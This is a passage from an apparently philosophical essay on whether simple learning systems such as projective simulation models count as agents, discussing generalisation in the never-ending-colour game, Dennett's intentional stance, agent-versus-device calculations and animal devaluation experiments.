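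So the system is flexible, but the traffic-light example does not show that it needs to generalise. Melnikov and colleagues acknowledge that, with only four inputs, the basic model can learn the right response to each one separately, so they designed a game in which it cannot do this.

### The never-ending-colour game

In the never-ending-colour game, the system sees an arrow that points in one of *n* directions and has to move in that direction. The arrow has a new colour in every round, never used before, but the colour doesn't affect the reward.

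The basic model treats each coloured arrow as a separate input, so every round adds a node with *n* new links, all with a weight of 1. The model picks one of these links at random and has a 1/*n* chance of being right. A correct move strengthens the link, as in the invasion game, but that link starts from a node that will never be active again, so neither more memory nor more time would help. With four directions and a reward of 1, the model has 1,000 input nodes after 1,000 rounds and about 250 links with a weight of 2.

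This case adds a condition to Räz's thesis that agency requires learning, which is that what a system learns must be able to affect what it does next. The basic model doesn't meet this condition. Its weights change in response to rewards, so by his account those 250 links have come to belong to it, but none of its outputs can come from them.

The generalising system creates a node for right arrows of any colour once it has seen two of them, and does the same for the other directions. It also soon has a catch-all node. It never creates a node for a colour, because no colour appears twice. When a walk passes through "any right arrow" and the system is rewarded for then moving right, the reward strengthens a link that the system can use again at the next right arrow, whatever its colour.

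### How well the generalising system does

A new input in this game has *n* + 2 links: one to each of the *n* outputs, one to the node for the arrow's direction and one to the catch-all node. These links are new, so each has a weight of 1, and the walk reaches the direction node with probability 1/(*n* + 2). This probability stays the same however long the training lasts, because every round begins at a new input node.

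Beyond that first hop the system can learn. Without damping, the link from each direction node to the correct output keeps growing, and in the long run a walk that reaches the node almost always ends in the right move. All other walks amount to guesses. A direct hop to an output is right once in *n* times. The catch-all node may have come to favour some output through past rewards, but it favours the same one for every arrow, so with equally common arrows it too is right once in *n* times. The long-run chance of success is therefore

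1/(*n* + 2) + [(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)] × 1/*n* = (1 + 2*n*)/(*n*(*n* + 2))

For two directions this is 5/8, or 0.625, against 0.5 for guessing. For four it is 9/24, or 0.375, against 0.25. Dividing the result by the chance level 1/*n* gives (1 + 2*n*)/(*n* + 2), which equals 2 − 3/(*n* + 2). This ratio grows with the number of directions but never reaches 2.

| Directions | Basic model | Generalising system, long run | Ratio | Average rounds to learn one arrow |
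|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 62.5% | 1.25 | 24 |
| 4 | 25% | 37.5% | 1.5 | 120 |
| 10 | 10% | 17.5% | 1.75 | 1,320 |
| 100 | 1% | just under 2% | 1.97 | about 1 million |

The last column uses the approximate formula for learning time that Melnikov and colleagues derive, *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2). In any round, a given arrow appears with a chance of 1/*n*, the walk goes to its direction node with a chance of 1/(*n* + 2), and from there it takes the correct link with a chance of 1/(*n* + 1). The average wait for all three to happen in the same round is the product of the denominators. The formula assumes that all the wildcard nodes exist from the beginning and that the reward is large enough for one success to be sufficient. It also ignores any rewards to the link between a direction node and the catch-all node. In simulations with 100,000 copies and a reward of 1,000, the learning curves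 were close to the predicted ones for two, three and five directions. With a reward of 1, learning was slower but ended at the same level.

### Why more irrelevant features help

Melnikov and colleagues also gave the arrows further features, such as a shape, that had nothing to do with the reward. Adding these features improves the long-run success rate. With four directions, the rate is 37.5 per cent when inputs have two features, about 44 per cent with three, 55 per cent with five and about 62 per cent with ten.

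The reason lies in the first hop. Each added feature doubles the number of wildcard nodes that fit an input, while the number of direct links to outputs stays the same. Half of the wildcard nodes include the arrow's direction, for example "any right arrow on a pentagon", and each of these can learn the correct move. If *K* is the number of features, the chance that the first hop reaches such a node is

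2^(*K* − 2) ÷ (*n* + 2^(*K* − 1))

As *K* grows, this approaches one half, and the success rate approaches (1 + 1/*n*)/2. The success rate is therefore limited to twice the chance level only when inputs have two features. With 1,024 directions and enough features, the system gets nearly half its moves right, while the basic model gets fewer than one in a thousand.

If the same move is always correct, whatever the features, the success rate approaches 100 per cent, because every wildcard node then leads to that move. However, the number of wildcard nodes can grow exponentially with the number of features, and the system has to learn the right response separately at each one. The physicists suggest deleting nodes that the system rarely uses.

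### Räz's conclusion

Räz uses the version of the game with two features and four directions. The basic model's outputs there are always random, while the generalising model draws on its experience and, he says, has a rudimentary form of agency. He concludes that in this game generalisation makes the difference between candidate agency and non-agency.

This follows from Räz's view that a defender's first output in the invasion game is not an action. In the never-ending-colour game, every round is like the first for the basic model. He still calls it a "potential agent", because it could act if the colours repeated. He does not require all agents to generalise, since he accepts the basic model as a candidate agent in the invasion game, where it never generalises.

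No colour ever returns in the game, which might make it seem contrived. Räz replies that real life is like this too, because we never meet exactly the same situation twice, only situations that are similar in some relevant respect. On this view, exact repetition belongs to abstract, formal settings.

The psychologist Roger Shepard had reached the same view by studying learning. Shepard (1987) argued that psychology's first general law should be a law of generalisation, because an object or situation is unlikely to recur in exactly the same form and context. Shepard and Kannappan built a network on this idea in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. It has 20 inputs in a row, like tones from low to high. Each input activates units in several inner layers, and units in higher layers respond to wider ranges of tones. When a response to one tone earns a reward, the links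 from all the units active at that moment grow stronger. A neighbouring tone activates some of the same units, so it produces the same response more weakly, and the response weakens exponentially with distance from the original tone. The shared units serve the same function as wildcard nodes, except that similarity in this network is a matter of degree.

This makes it plausible that animals have to generalise to learn anything. But it doesn't quite establish what Räz needs, because a new situation may produce a familiar input. A thermostat's sensor may read 18 degrees on two different mornings, and any system with coarse senses receives the same input from many different situations. In the invasion game, for example, the two input nodes register only an arrow's direction. Räz himself remarks that our perceptions are always classified in some respect. If so, something has to sort situations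 into kinds before a system can learn from them, but this could happen before the input reaches the network.

The generalising system also needs this kind of help. Eva, Ried and colleagues (2022) point out in *How a Minimal Learning Agent can Infer the Existence of Unobserved Variables* that it succeeds only if it receives colour and direction as separate pieces of information and if ignoring one of them is a good strategy.

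### Which outputs are actions?

Räz writes that the generalising model learns to connect the directions with the correct action "with high probability". In the long run, a walk that reaches a direction node does almost always take the learned link to an output, but the system as a whole does not respond correctly to an arrow with high probability. With four directions, only one walk in six goes first to the node that carries the learned response, and a fully trained system still moves the wrong way in five rounds out of eight.

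In 24 rounds with four directions, a fully trained system will on average do the following:

- In 16 rounds the walk goes straight to an output, and 4 of these moves are right.
- In 4 rounds it goes to the direction node, and all 4 moves are right.
- In 4 rounds it goes to the catch-all node, and 1 move is right.

Five of the nine correct moves are lucky. In the game with two features and *n* directions, what the system has learned about the arrows accounts for *n*/(1 + 2*n*) of its correct moves, which is less than half for any *n*.

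Räz's own rule about first outputs makes this a problem for him. In the 16 direct rounds, the walk uses a new link whose weight the designer set. Only that weight and a random number determine the move, so by his rule it is not an action. Such outputs gradually disappear in the invasion game as the learned weights grow, but in the never-ending-colour game they permanently remain two thirds of the total.

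The rounds that go through the catch-all node are harder to classify. Past rewards shaped that node's links, so by the test of origin these rounds belong to the system. But the links favour the same move whatever the arrow, which is more like a superstition than a skill. Even if these rounds count, experience contributes to only a third of the system's outputs, a share that a basic defender in the invasion game reaches after a single block.

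Räz could accept that the system acts only now and then. This is not absurd, since people also do things, such as sneezing, that are not actions. Nobody could tell from the outside which moves were actions, because a lucky move to the right looks exactly like a learned one, but in the toy system anyone can check by reading the path of the walk. He could also say that agency depends on whether the system as a whole can draw on its experience, not on whether it did so in a particular round. That would save the claim that the system is a candidate agent, but it would give no reason to count most of its outputs as actions.

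Müller and Briegel interpret the chance transitions in a PS network as an agent's considerations. This makes little sense in the basic model, where the walk is a single hop. When a longer walk goes from a purple right arrow to "any right arrow" and then to a move, the middle step can at least be read as the consideration that this is a right arrow. But with four directions, two walks in three still have no middle step.

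Melnikov and colleagues describe a remedy that Räz does not discuss. They let the system repeat the walk many times before it moves and then make the move that came up most often. For this remedy they removed the catch-all node, partly because the system learns faster without it. The node could also produce a tie. If it always led left, a system shown a right arrow would arrive at "left" as often as at "right".

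Without that node, a trained system with four directions reaches the correct output in 40% of walks and each of the three wrong outputs in 20%. If it takes 100 walks and chooses the most common output, it makes the correct move about 99% of the time. Voting doesn't help the basic model, because its fresh links are all equal. With voting, the phrase "with high probability" is accurate, and the learned response helps to decide every move instead of one in six. The contrast Räz draws between the two models is therefore much stronger in this version than in the one he describes.

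## The view that agency depends on how a system is described

Räz can't decide which of the generalising system's moves are actions without knowing where its weights came from and which path each walk took. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) defends a view on which neither matters. He is writing about belief, but his test also applies to agency. On this test, a system is an agent if treating it as a rational agent is a reliable way to predict what it does, even if it has never learned anything.

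### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict a system's behaviour. From the physical stance, one uses what the system is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, one ignores the mechanism and assumes that the system will behave as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, one works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever satisfies those wants if those beliefs are true.

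The intentional stance works on people almost all the time. It also works on clams, chess computers and, to a lesser extent, thermostats. A thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is at 18, so it turns on the boiler. Dennett would grant it about half a dozen beliefs, but admits that even this is generous, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment.

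Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating a room, so there is more reason to say that its states are about heat. Dennett sees "no magic moment" at which real representation begins. By this measure, the case for representation in the PS defender is about as weak as in the plain thermostat, because the defender's two input nodes would work just as well with any other pair of signals.

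### What is real about the pattern

If agency depends on prediction, it may seem to depend on who is predicting. Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians clever enough to predict every particle in a human body, who would therefore not need the intentional stance. From their point of view, it seems, we would not have beliefs.

Dennett replies that the Martians could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he telephones an order for 500 shares, but they would not see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is a "perfectly objective" matter. Dennett describes this view as a mild form of realism, though philosophers often call it instrumentalism.

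In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. For example, listing a picture of 900 black or white dots one by one takes 900 bits. If the dots form black and white bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits.

To apply this test to the defenders, suppose someone who knows which arrows appeared wants to record a defender's moves over 1,000 rounds. A full list takes 1,000 bits. If a trained defender makes the right move 10 times in 11, "it goes the way the arrow points, with these exceptions" takes about 440 bits with efficient coding. For the hard-wired model, the sentence needs no exceptions. For the random model, no method of description is shorter on average than the full list.

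There is a real pattern in the behaviour of the trained and the hard-wired defender, but it needn't be a pattern of agency. The intentional description, "it tries to block the attacker", saves no work here, because "it goes the way the arrow points" describes the same moves at about the same length without mentioning a goal. An intentional description saves a great deal of work in Dennett's example of a chess-playing computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule. Even if the computer never learns, one could predict its next move by looking for a good chess move instead of calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps.

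Dennett also accepts that two conflicting patterns can be equally real. Two people might attribute different beliefs and desires to the same woman and both make money betting on what she does, although each is sometimes wrong where the other is right. He thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

### Agents and devices as a calculation

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between the two kinds of description into a calculation. They describe a device directly by the outputs it gives for its inputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. The calculation starts with a list of device hypotheses and a list of goals, each with a weight that reflects how plausible it is before any observation. Every hypothesis gives the observed behaviour some probability. The weighted average over the devices is *M*d, and the weighted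 average over the goals is *M*g. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

probability that the system is an agent = *M*g ÷ (*M*g + *M*d)

To test this, they moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under each device hypothesis, the triangle's next move depended only on its previous move and on what was directly in front of it. That gave 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there were about 280 trillion fixed rules. There were only four goal hypotheses, one for each balloon. Both kinds of hypothesis allowed for mistakes.

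When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable on the agent list as on the device list, so the probability that it was an agent was about 99.9 per cent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 200 million times as probable on the device list as on the agent list. An agent can also be inefficient. The triangle once took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but it was still classified as an agent because that balloon is hard to reach.

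The calculation classified a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps as a device, with a probability of 92 per cent. The probability is this high because the calculation compares only the device list and the agent list, and the device list fits the path less badly. Neither list explains the path. Pure guessing, with a chance of 1/4 for each move, makes the path about 20 times as probable as the device list does and about 240 times as probable as the agent list does.

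### The three defenders

The invasion game has two arrows and two moves, so there are only four fixed rules: go with the arrow, go against it, always go right, or always go left. As long as the arrows keep their meaning, each rule is also the best way to pursue some goal. Going with the arrow blocks the attacker, going against it lets him through, and the other two rules suit a defender that wants to be further right or further left. If both lists contain these four entries, with equal weights and the same allowance for mistakes, any given record is equally probable under either list. For each of the three defenders, the probability that it is an agent then stays at one half, however long anyone watches.

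Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple descriptions of it.

Reversing the arrows after a long stable period breaks the tie, because the hard-wired defender continues to follow them. If every hypothesis allows one mistake in ten, each such move is nine times as probable under the rule "go with the arrow" as under the goal "block the attacker". After five such moves, the odds are 59,049 to 1 in favour of a device.

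The trained PS defender also follows the arrow at first, so it looks like a device. As it relearns, each block shifts the odds back toward the goal by a factor of nine, and the goal becomes the better description once the defender's blocks since the reversal outnumber its misses. The random model's moves fit every entry badly, both before and after the reversal.

The learner therefore ranks above the other two, as it does for Räz, but the calculation uses only behaviour. Suppose an engineer copies a trained defender's weights into a new defender with the same learning rule. The two have the same chance of every future move, so their future behaviour gives no reason to treat only one of them as an agent. On Räz's account, however, the new defender has not learned those weights and does not own them.

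In later work, Dennett gave history a role, holding that we cannot identify an animal's beliefs without knowing what evolution designed it to do. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, objects that people explained behaviour by beliefs and desires for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution. Bennett argues that what matters is how the animal behaves, or would behave, in various surroundings. This seems right for a theory based on prediction, and on this view we need not ask whether the defender learned its weights.

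But the learner's advantage depends on which hypotheses are on the lists. Orseau and colleagues' general definition of a device is any function that takes the whole history of inputs and outputs and gives a probability for each next output. The PS learning rule is such a function if rewards count as inputs. Once it is on the device list, it predicts how far the defender's success will fall after the reversal and how quickly it will recover, whereas under the goal "block the attacker" the whole slump has to count as a series of mistakes.

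A better agent hypothesis would be that the defender has an outdated belief about the arrows, and Orseau and colleagues do allow agents that learn about their surroundings. But to predict how long the slump lasts, this hypothesis must specify how the belief changes. It would then contain something like the learning rule as well as a goal, so the device description is likely to be shorter. Räz thinks the network's simplicity merely makes us hesitate to call it an agent, but on the predictive view it is a reason to deny that the network is one.

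The policy network in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, is the opposite case. It plays well even without looking ahead, so it is as reactive as the hard-wired defender. But describing it mechanically takes a long list of seemingly arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is a very short description.

### Four choices that come first

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every judgement about a system's agency depends on prior choices, which together make up a "reference frame". They start from a definition of an agent as a system that is distinct from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal.

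Before judging whether a system is an agent, someone has to decide what counts as part of it. In Niels Bohr's example, a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. The PS defender's learning rule can likewise belong to the defender or its surroundings. If it belongs to the defender, the defender receives arrows and rewards and changes its own weights. Otherwise, the defender is just four weights and a random draw, and it never learns because something outside it changes the weights.

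Abel and colleagues do not base their argument on boundaries alone. They anticipate the objection that the two boundaries mark out two different systems, which would explain why only one of them learns.

The second condition excludes a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it, because the energy came from the ball, but it includes a bird that flaps its wings. In less obvious cases, a causal test can check whether a system would adapt, but the result can depend on which variables the causal model contains. A model of the invasion game might begin with the defender's weights, or it might also include the designer who chose the learning rule, in which case one can trace the defender's moves back to the designer.

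Goals are harder still to pin down, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to want that. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell stated this problem mathematically in their work on inferring rewards from behaviour. If every outcome has a reward of zero, no choice is better than any other, so that reward is consistent with any behaviour. Some further principle must exclude such empty goals. In the defender's case, "block the attacker" and "collect rewards" predict the same moves in the ordinary game. If the experimenter started rewarding misses, only "collect rewards" would predict that the defender learns to miss.

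Which of the three defenders adapt depends on what counts as adapting. If the output only has to depend on the input, even the hard-wired model adapts. If the response to the same arrow has to change with experience, only the PS model adapts. If the learning rule is treated as a single fixed function of everything that has happened so far, not even the PS model adapts.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but they offer no formal proof. They show that a judgement of agency requires some choice, which is a weaker claim than that all choices are equally good. They suggest predictive power as one way to choose a frame, and it does help in the toy system. Someone who draws the boundary around the four weights alone can predict the next move as well as anyone, but will wrongly expect the defender to follow the arrows for ever after a reversal. For predictions over many rounds, the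 learning rule belongs inside the boundary. The choice of frame depends on what one wants to predict, but once that is settled, which frame predicts it better is a matter of fact.

### The rock in the bowl

A rock released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and returns there if pushed back up. We can predict this by assuming the rock has the goal of getting to the bottom, so the rock seems to be an agent. Dennett considers a more absurd case, a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is. If rocks and lecterns are agents, then everything is, and the word "agent" is useless.

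Dennett answers that attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern doesn't help us predict what it will do, because we already knew it would not move and invented its wishes to fit. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about a falling stone. If we say the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly. The rock in the bowl also overshoots the bottom and rolls up the other side, which we wouldn't expect if it only wanted to be at the bottom. We can add conditions to the goal until it fits the motion, but then it restates the physics at greater length.

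This reply requires a measure of simplicity, and the choice of measure affects the result. In the most general version of their calculation, Orseau and colleagues weight each hypothesis by 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. But a program that works out the best moves for any given goal is itself a device, so adding it to any agent hypothesis produces a device hypothesis that is longer by a fixed number of bits. The evidence for an agent over a device can then never exceed a fixed ratio, however long the record.

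They therefore consider a measure that also penalises devices for long computing times. But this measure does not penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest weighting goals by 2^−2ℓ, which reduces the weight of a ten-bit goal from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. This change is unlikely to affect whether the rock counts as an agent, but it could easily determine whether a thermostat does.

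Millhouse (2021) requires the interpretation itself to be simple. He argues that if a physical system really has a pattern, a short program should be able to extract that pattern from the system. This would exclude patterns that come entirely from the interpreter.

Bennett relies instead on the range of situations that a system can handle. According to his "unity condition", we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if this unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. We can describe everything it does with one stimulus and one movement, so we don't need to say that it wants food. We would have a reason to say so if the animal behaved in many ways in many kinds of surroundings, and these episodes had nothing in common except that the behaviour was likely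 to bring it food.

The rock fails this condition. If the side of the bowl has a dent, the rock may get stuck in it, while a hungry animal would look for another way down to its food. The thermostat also fails, because one simple mechanism explains every case.

The PS defender is closer to the borderline. In the stable game, two sentences about arrows and moves describe it completely. If the arrows change meaning from time to time, the defender sometimes goes right and sometimes goes left in response to a right arrow, and most of these responses share the feature that they had recently blocked the attacker. This is the kind of unity that Bennett looks for, although two arrows and two moves provide very little of it. A single simple mechanism, the learning rule, also explains all of it. Bennett regards the condition as a matter of degree, with some things not meeting it at all, and the defender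 at best barely meets it.

### Several dimensions instead of one line

If agency comes in degrees, there may be more than one scale. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, propose to describe each agent as a point in a space with several dimensions, each of them a capacity that a system can have to a greater or lesser extent. They begin with seven:

- representing the surroundings, its own state and the available behaviours
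- having goals and using its resources to pursue them
- expecting more value from some behaviours than from others
- selecting and starting a behaviour
- planning and monitoring its own progress
- learning from differences between what it expected and what happened
- doing all this without outside control

A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any agency beyond a fixed set of responses to stimuli. The larva of a sponge has somewhat more. It cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and responds to the amount of dust also has limited agency. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents, provided we keep their limits in mind.

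The hard-wired defender is much like the light switch. The PS defender registers two arrows and selects a move, but it does not plan, and it scores lower on learning than one might expect. Chai and Railton define learning as revising expectations when they turn out to be wrong, and the basic PS model has no expectations to revise. Its rule adds the same reward to a link whether or not a block was likely. The weights are not estimates of reward either, because without damping they keep growing even though every block earns the same reward. The model changes with experience, which is enough for Räz's purposes, but it does not learn in Chai and Railton's richer sense.

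A profile of this kind is more informative than a yes or no. It explains why people disagree about the thermostat, which scores above zero on only one or two dimensions. It also lets us compare systems that are good at different things. But it leaves open where agency begins, because Chai and Railton still want to exclude a grain of sand that moves about in a current, even if its path looks just like the larva's. They argue that the best explanation of the larva's behaviour is that it uses its resources to accomplish a task, and that no such explanation fits the sand. This is close to Dennett's test, but it adds the idea of a task, and a successful prediction does not show whether the task belongs to the system or only to the person describing it.

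## The view that an agent must act for the sake of an outcome

A trained PS defender moves right at a right arrow because that move earned rewards in the past. This doesn't settle whether it moves right in order to block the attacker. Psychologists have long asked the same question about rats that press levers for food. Many reserve "action" for learned behaviour that depends on what the animal expects to get from it, and call other learned behaviour habit. If agency requires action in this sense, a system that has only habits is not an agent, however much it has learned.

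### From the puzzle box to belief and desire

In the 1890s Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a string or pressing a lever. A cat would claw and bite at everything for several minutes, hit on the right movement by luck, and get out sooner on later trials. According to Thorndike's Law of Effect, satisfying consequences strengthen the link between a situation and the response that preceded them. Blaisdell (2017) points out in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* that, under this law, the consequence strengthens the link but isn't part of what the cat learns. The basic PS model is close to a numerical version of this law.

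Edward Tolman thought that animals also learn what to expect. In one experiment from his laboratory, rats ran a maze nine times for bran mash, which they liked, and on the tenth run found sunflower seeds, which they liked less. On the eleventh run they were slower than before, and even slower than rats that had only ever found seeds, as if they were disappointed. The PS learning rule predicts that they would run more readily than the seed-only rats. If mash adds 2 to a link's weight and seeds add 1, the weight after those ten runs is 20, against 11 for a model that found seeds every time.

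Acting for the sake of an outcome requires desire as well as expectation. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) restate two conditions they set in 1990 for explaining an animal's behaviour by its mental states. The behaviour must depend on a belief that the action causes the outcome, and on a desire for that outcome. A rat has no reason to press a lever for food unless it both believes that pressing delivers food and wants the food. The belief and desire must also combine rationally, so that changing either one changes the behaviour in a way that makes sense.

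Heyes and Dickinson insist on experiments because people find it hard not to explain behaviour in terms of belief and desire, even when a sunflower turns towards the light. Evolution also fits animals to their usual surroundings, so even a blind reflex looks sensible there. An experimenter therefore has to create a situation in which reflex and reason lead to different behaviour.

One example is a pigeon that pecks at a light because the light has always signalled food. The experimenter then withholds the food whenever the pigeon pecks, so the light no longer signals food and the pecking dies out. Once the pigeon stops pecking, food follows the light again and the pecking returns. One bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, the meals it got by not pecking should have discouraged it from pecking, but they started it pecking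 again.

### The devaluation test

The desire condition needs a test that makes an outcome worthless without giving the animal a chance to relearn its response. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, designed one with three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received a second type, which came regardless of what they did.
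2. Away from the lever, the experimenters made one of the foods repulsive by pairing it with a mild poison. For the experimental group this was the food that the lever had delivered, and for the control group it was the other food.
3. The rats returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing, and the experimenters counted how often they pressed.

The rats could not associate the illness with pressing because it happened elsewhere, and no food arrived during the test, so it could not discourage them from pressing. A rat that pressed merely because pressing had produced food in the past should have pressed as much as ever. In both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, rats averse to the lever's food pressed less than the control rats. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference, and later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

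Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla made the test more specific in 1985. Their rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one of which produced food pellets and the other a sugar solution. After the experimenters paired one of the foods with illness, the rats cut back on the response that had produced it but not on the other response. Each rat had evidently learned which response led to which food.

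The result depends on how long the training lasts. In 1982 Christopher Adams gave some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500 before making the food repulsive. In the test, the first group pressed less than rats that still liked the food, but the second pressed just as much. Later work found a similar effect in people. Dickinson argued that the cause is the steady rate at which a well-practised rat presses, rather than the number of presses itself. At a steady rate, the rat no longer experiences how its rewards vary with its pressing, so it loses track of the connection. On this account, the same movement can be an action or a habit, depending on how the animal was trained.

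A failed test is also not conclusive. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes an experiment in which sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two responses in a fixed order for sugar solution. Half of them received a nausea-inducing injection straight after drinking the solution, and half received it six hours later, too late to associate the nausea with the sugar. When tested without sugar the next day, the first group made the second response, the one closest to the reward, less often than the other group, but made the first response just as often. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again before the test made the first response less often too. So a rat may have to taste something again to find out that it no longer wants it. Rescorla disputed that this is always necessary,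 but when it is, an experimenter can mistake a goal-directed response for a habit.

### Running the test on the PS model

This kind of mistake is impossible in the toy system because anyone can read the weights. Suppose a basic PS model has one input, the sight of the chamber, and two outputs, pressing the lever for pellets and pulling the chain for sugar. Each success earns a reward of 1. After nine successes with each output, both links have a weight of 10, and the model chooses each output with probability 1/2.

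When the pellets become worthless, the chance of a lever press stays at 1/2 throughout a test without food, because unrewarded outputs add nothing to either weight and any damping shrinks both equally. Telling the model that pellets are now bad would not help either, because a pellet and a sip of sugar each increased a weight by 1, and the network has no record of which reward caused which increase.

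The model adjusts only once its actions deliver food again. If a pellet now earns 0 and sugar still earns 1, the chain's link grows, and after ten more successes with the chain the chance of pulling it is 20/30. Shea (2008), in *Concepts in Decision Making*, says the habit system in animals also needs considerable experience of missing rewards before it changes its preferences. Some rats behave this way. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, rats with a new aversion to their food went to the food tray less often but kept pressing the lever at the old rate. Once presses delivered the repulsive food again, the rats that had received only saline before the tests pressed less. If the pellet were a second input with its own links to "eat" and "refuse", a PS model could likewise learn to refuse every pellet while still pressing the lever that produces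 them.

The belief condition has a test of its own, in which the experimenter starts giving the food away. An animal that presses because pressing causes food should lose interest when food comes just as often without a press. Suppose the PS model has weights of 10 for pressing and 1 for waiting, and now earns a reward of 1 whatever it does. With a chance of 10/11 it presses and the chance of pressing rises to 11/12. With a chance of 1/11 it waits and the chance of pressing falls to 10/12. The average is

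(10/11) × (11/12) + (1/11) × (10/12) = 10/11

The same holds for every later round, so on average free food never weakens the preference. Damping does weaken it, but very slowly. With γ at 0.02 and a reward in every round, the difference between the two weights eventually halves about every 900 rounds.

The model still does better than the pigeon when pecking cancels the food. If it starts with weights of 10 for pecking and 1 for waiting, and only waiting earns a reward, the two become equally likely after about 37 trials on average. After that, waiting becomes more and more probable, and no cycle begins. The model's behaviour therefore responds to consequences, but only to those that have already followed its own outputs, one reward at a time.

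### What the model would need to pass

To pass the devaluation test, the model needs a record of which outcome follows each output, and a value for each outcome that can change without the model producing the output that leads to it. The model must then use both to choose its output.

A few small additions to the model would be enough. The network could have a node for pellets and a node for sugar, and the walk could continue from each output to the outcome that usually follows it before the system moves. Briegel and De las Cuevas's reflection mechanism, which restarts a walk that has taken a badly tagged link, would also have to be modified, because its tags are on links and change only after the system has used them. If the tags were on the outcome nodes instead, an illness could change the pellet tag directly. A walk that arrived at "pellets" would then start again, and the model would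 press the lever only if all *R* permitted attempts led there. The chance of this is (1/2)^*R*, or 1/4 with two attempts and about 3 per cent with five. Pressing would drop the first time the model was shown the chamber after the illness, before it had pressed again. To respond to free food, the model would also need a record of how often pellets arrive when it does not press.

de Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that networks of associations can capture the psychology of belief and desire. This supports calling the modified network's few extra numbers a belief and a desire, though that may seem generous. In some of the theories they review, the thought of a goal leads to the response that once achieved it. In others, the system starts with the possible responses and then evaluates the outcome of each, as the modified network does. If de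 Wit and Dickinson are right, a simple system can act for the sake of an outcome, but the basic model lacks the connections it needs to do so.

These connections have a practical advantage. Blaisdell observes that a rat is more likely to survive one poisoning than many, so it benefits from no longer seeking a food as soon as the food proves harmful, instead of waiting for every habit to fade. Dennett calls creatures "Skinnerian" if they try out responses blindly and keep those that are rewarded, and "Popperian" if they can first test responses against what they know. The basic PS model is purely Skinnerian.

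### Butlin's two levels

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) assigns the two kinds of system to different levels. Artificial systems that learn from reward meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. If they also use a model of their surroundings to work out what each possible output would lead to before producing one, they can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

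The modified network searches one step ahead, so it would be a very small example of the second level. If it pulls the chain after the pellets have become repulsive, we can explain its choice by the fact that the chain leads to sugar and sugar is still worth having. We can correctly explain the basic model's choices only by its past rewards. The devaluation test and Butlin's second level therefore identify much the same ability.

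It is not clear that the basic model reaches even the first level. In his earlier paper on goals, Butlin based the agency of reinforcement learners on their sensitivity to the instrumental value of outputs. Unlike systems that learn from examples labelled with the correct answers, such as most image classifiers, reinforcement learners perform well over a whole episode by exploiting the way their outputs affect later inputs. The invasion game offers no such effect to exploit, because the defender's move has no influence on which arrow the attacker shows next. In the grid world, every step determines what the system meets next, and the glow mechanism rewards the early steps too. By this criterion, the same learning rule is a better candidate for minimal agency in the grid world than in the invasion game.

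### Modelling as the mark of agency

If searching ahead requires a model of the surroundings, one might use modelling as the criterion for agency. Whether this makes it harder or easier for a system to qualify as an agent depends on what counts as a model.

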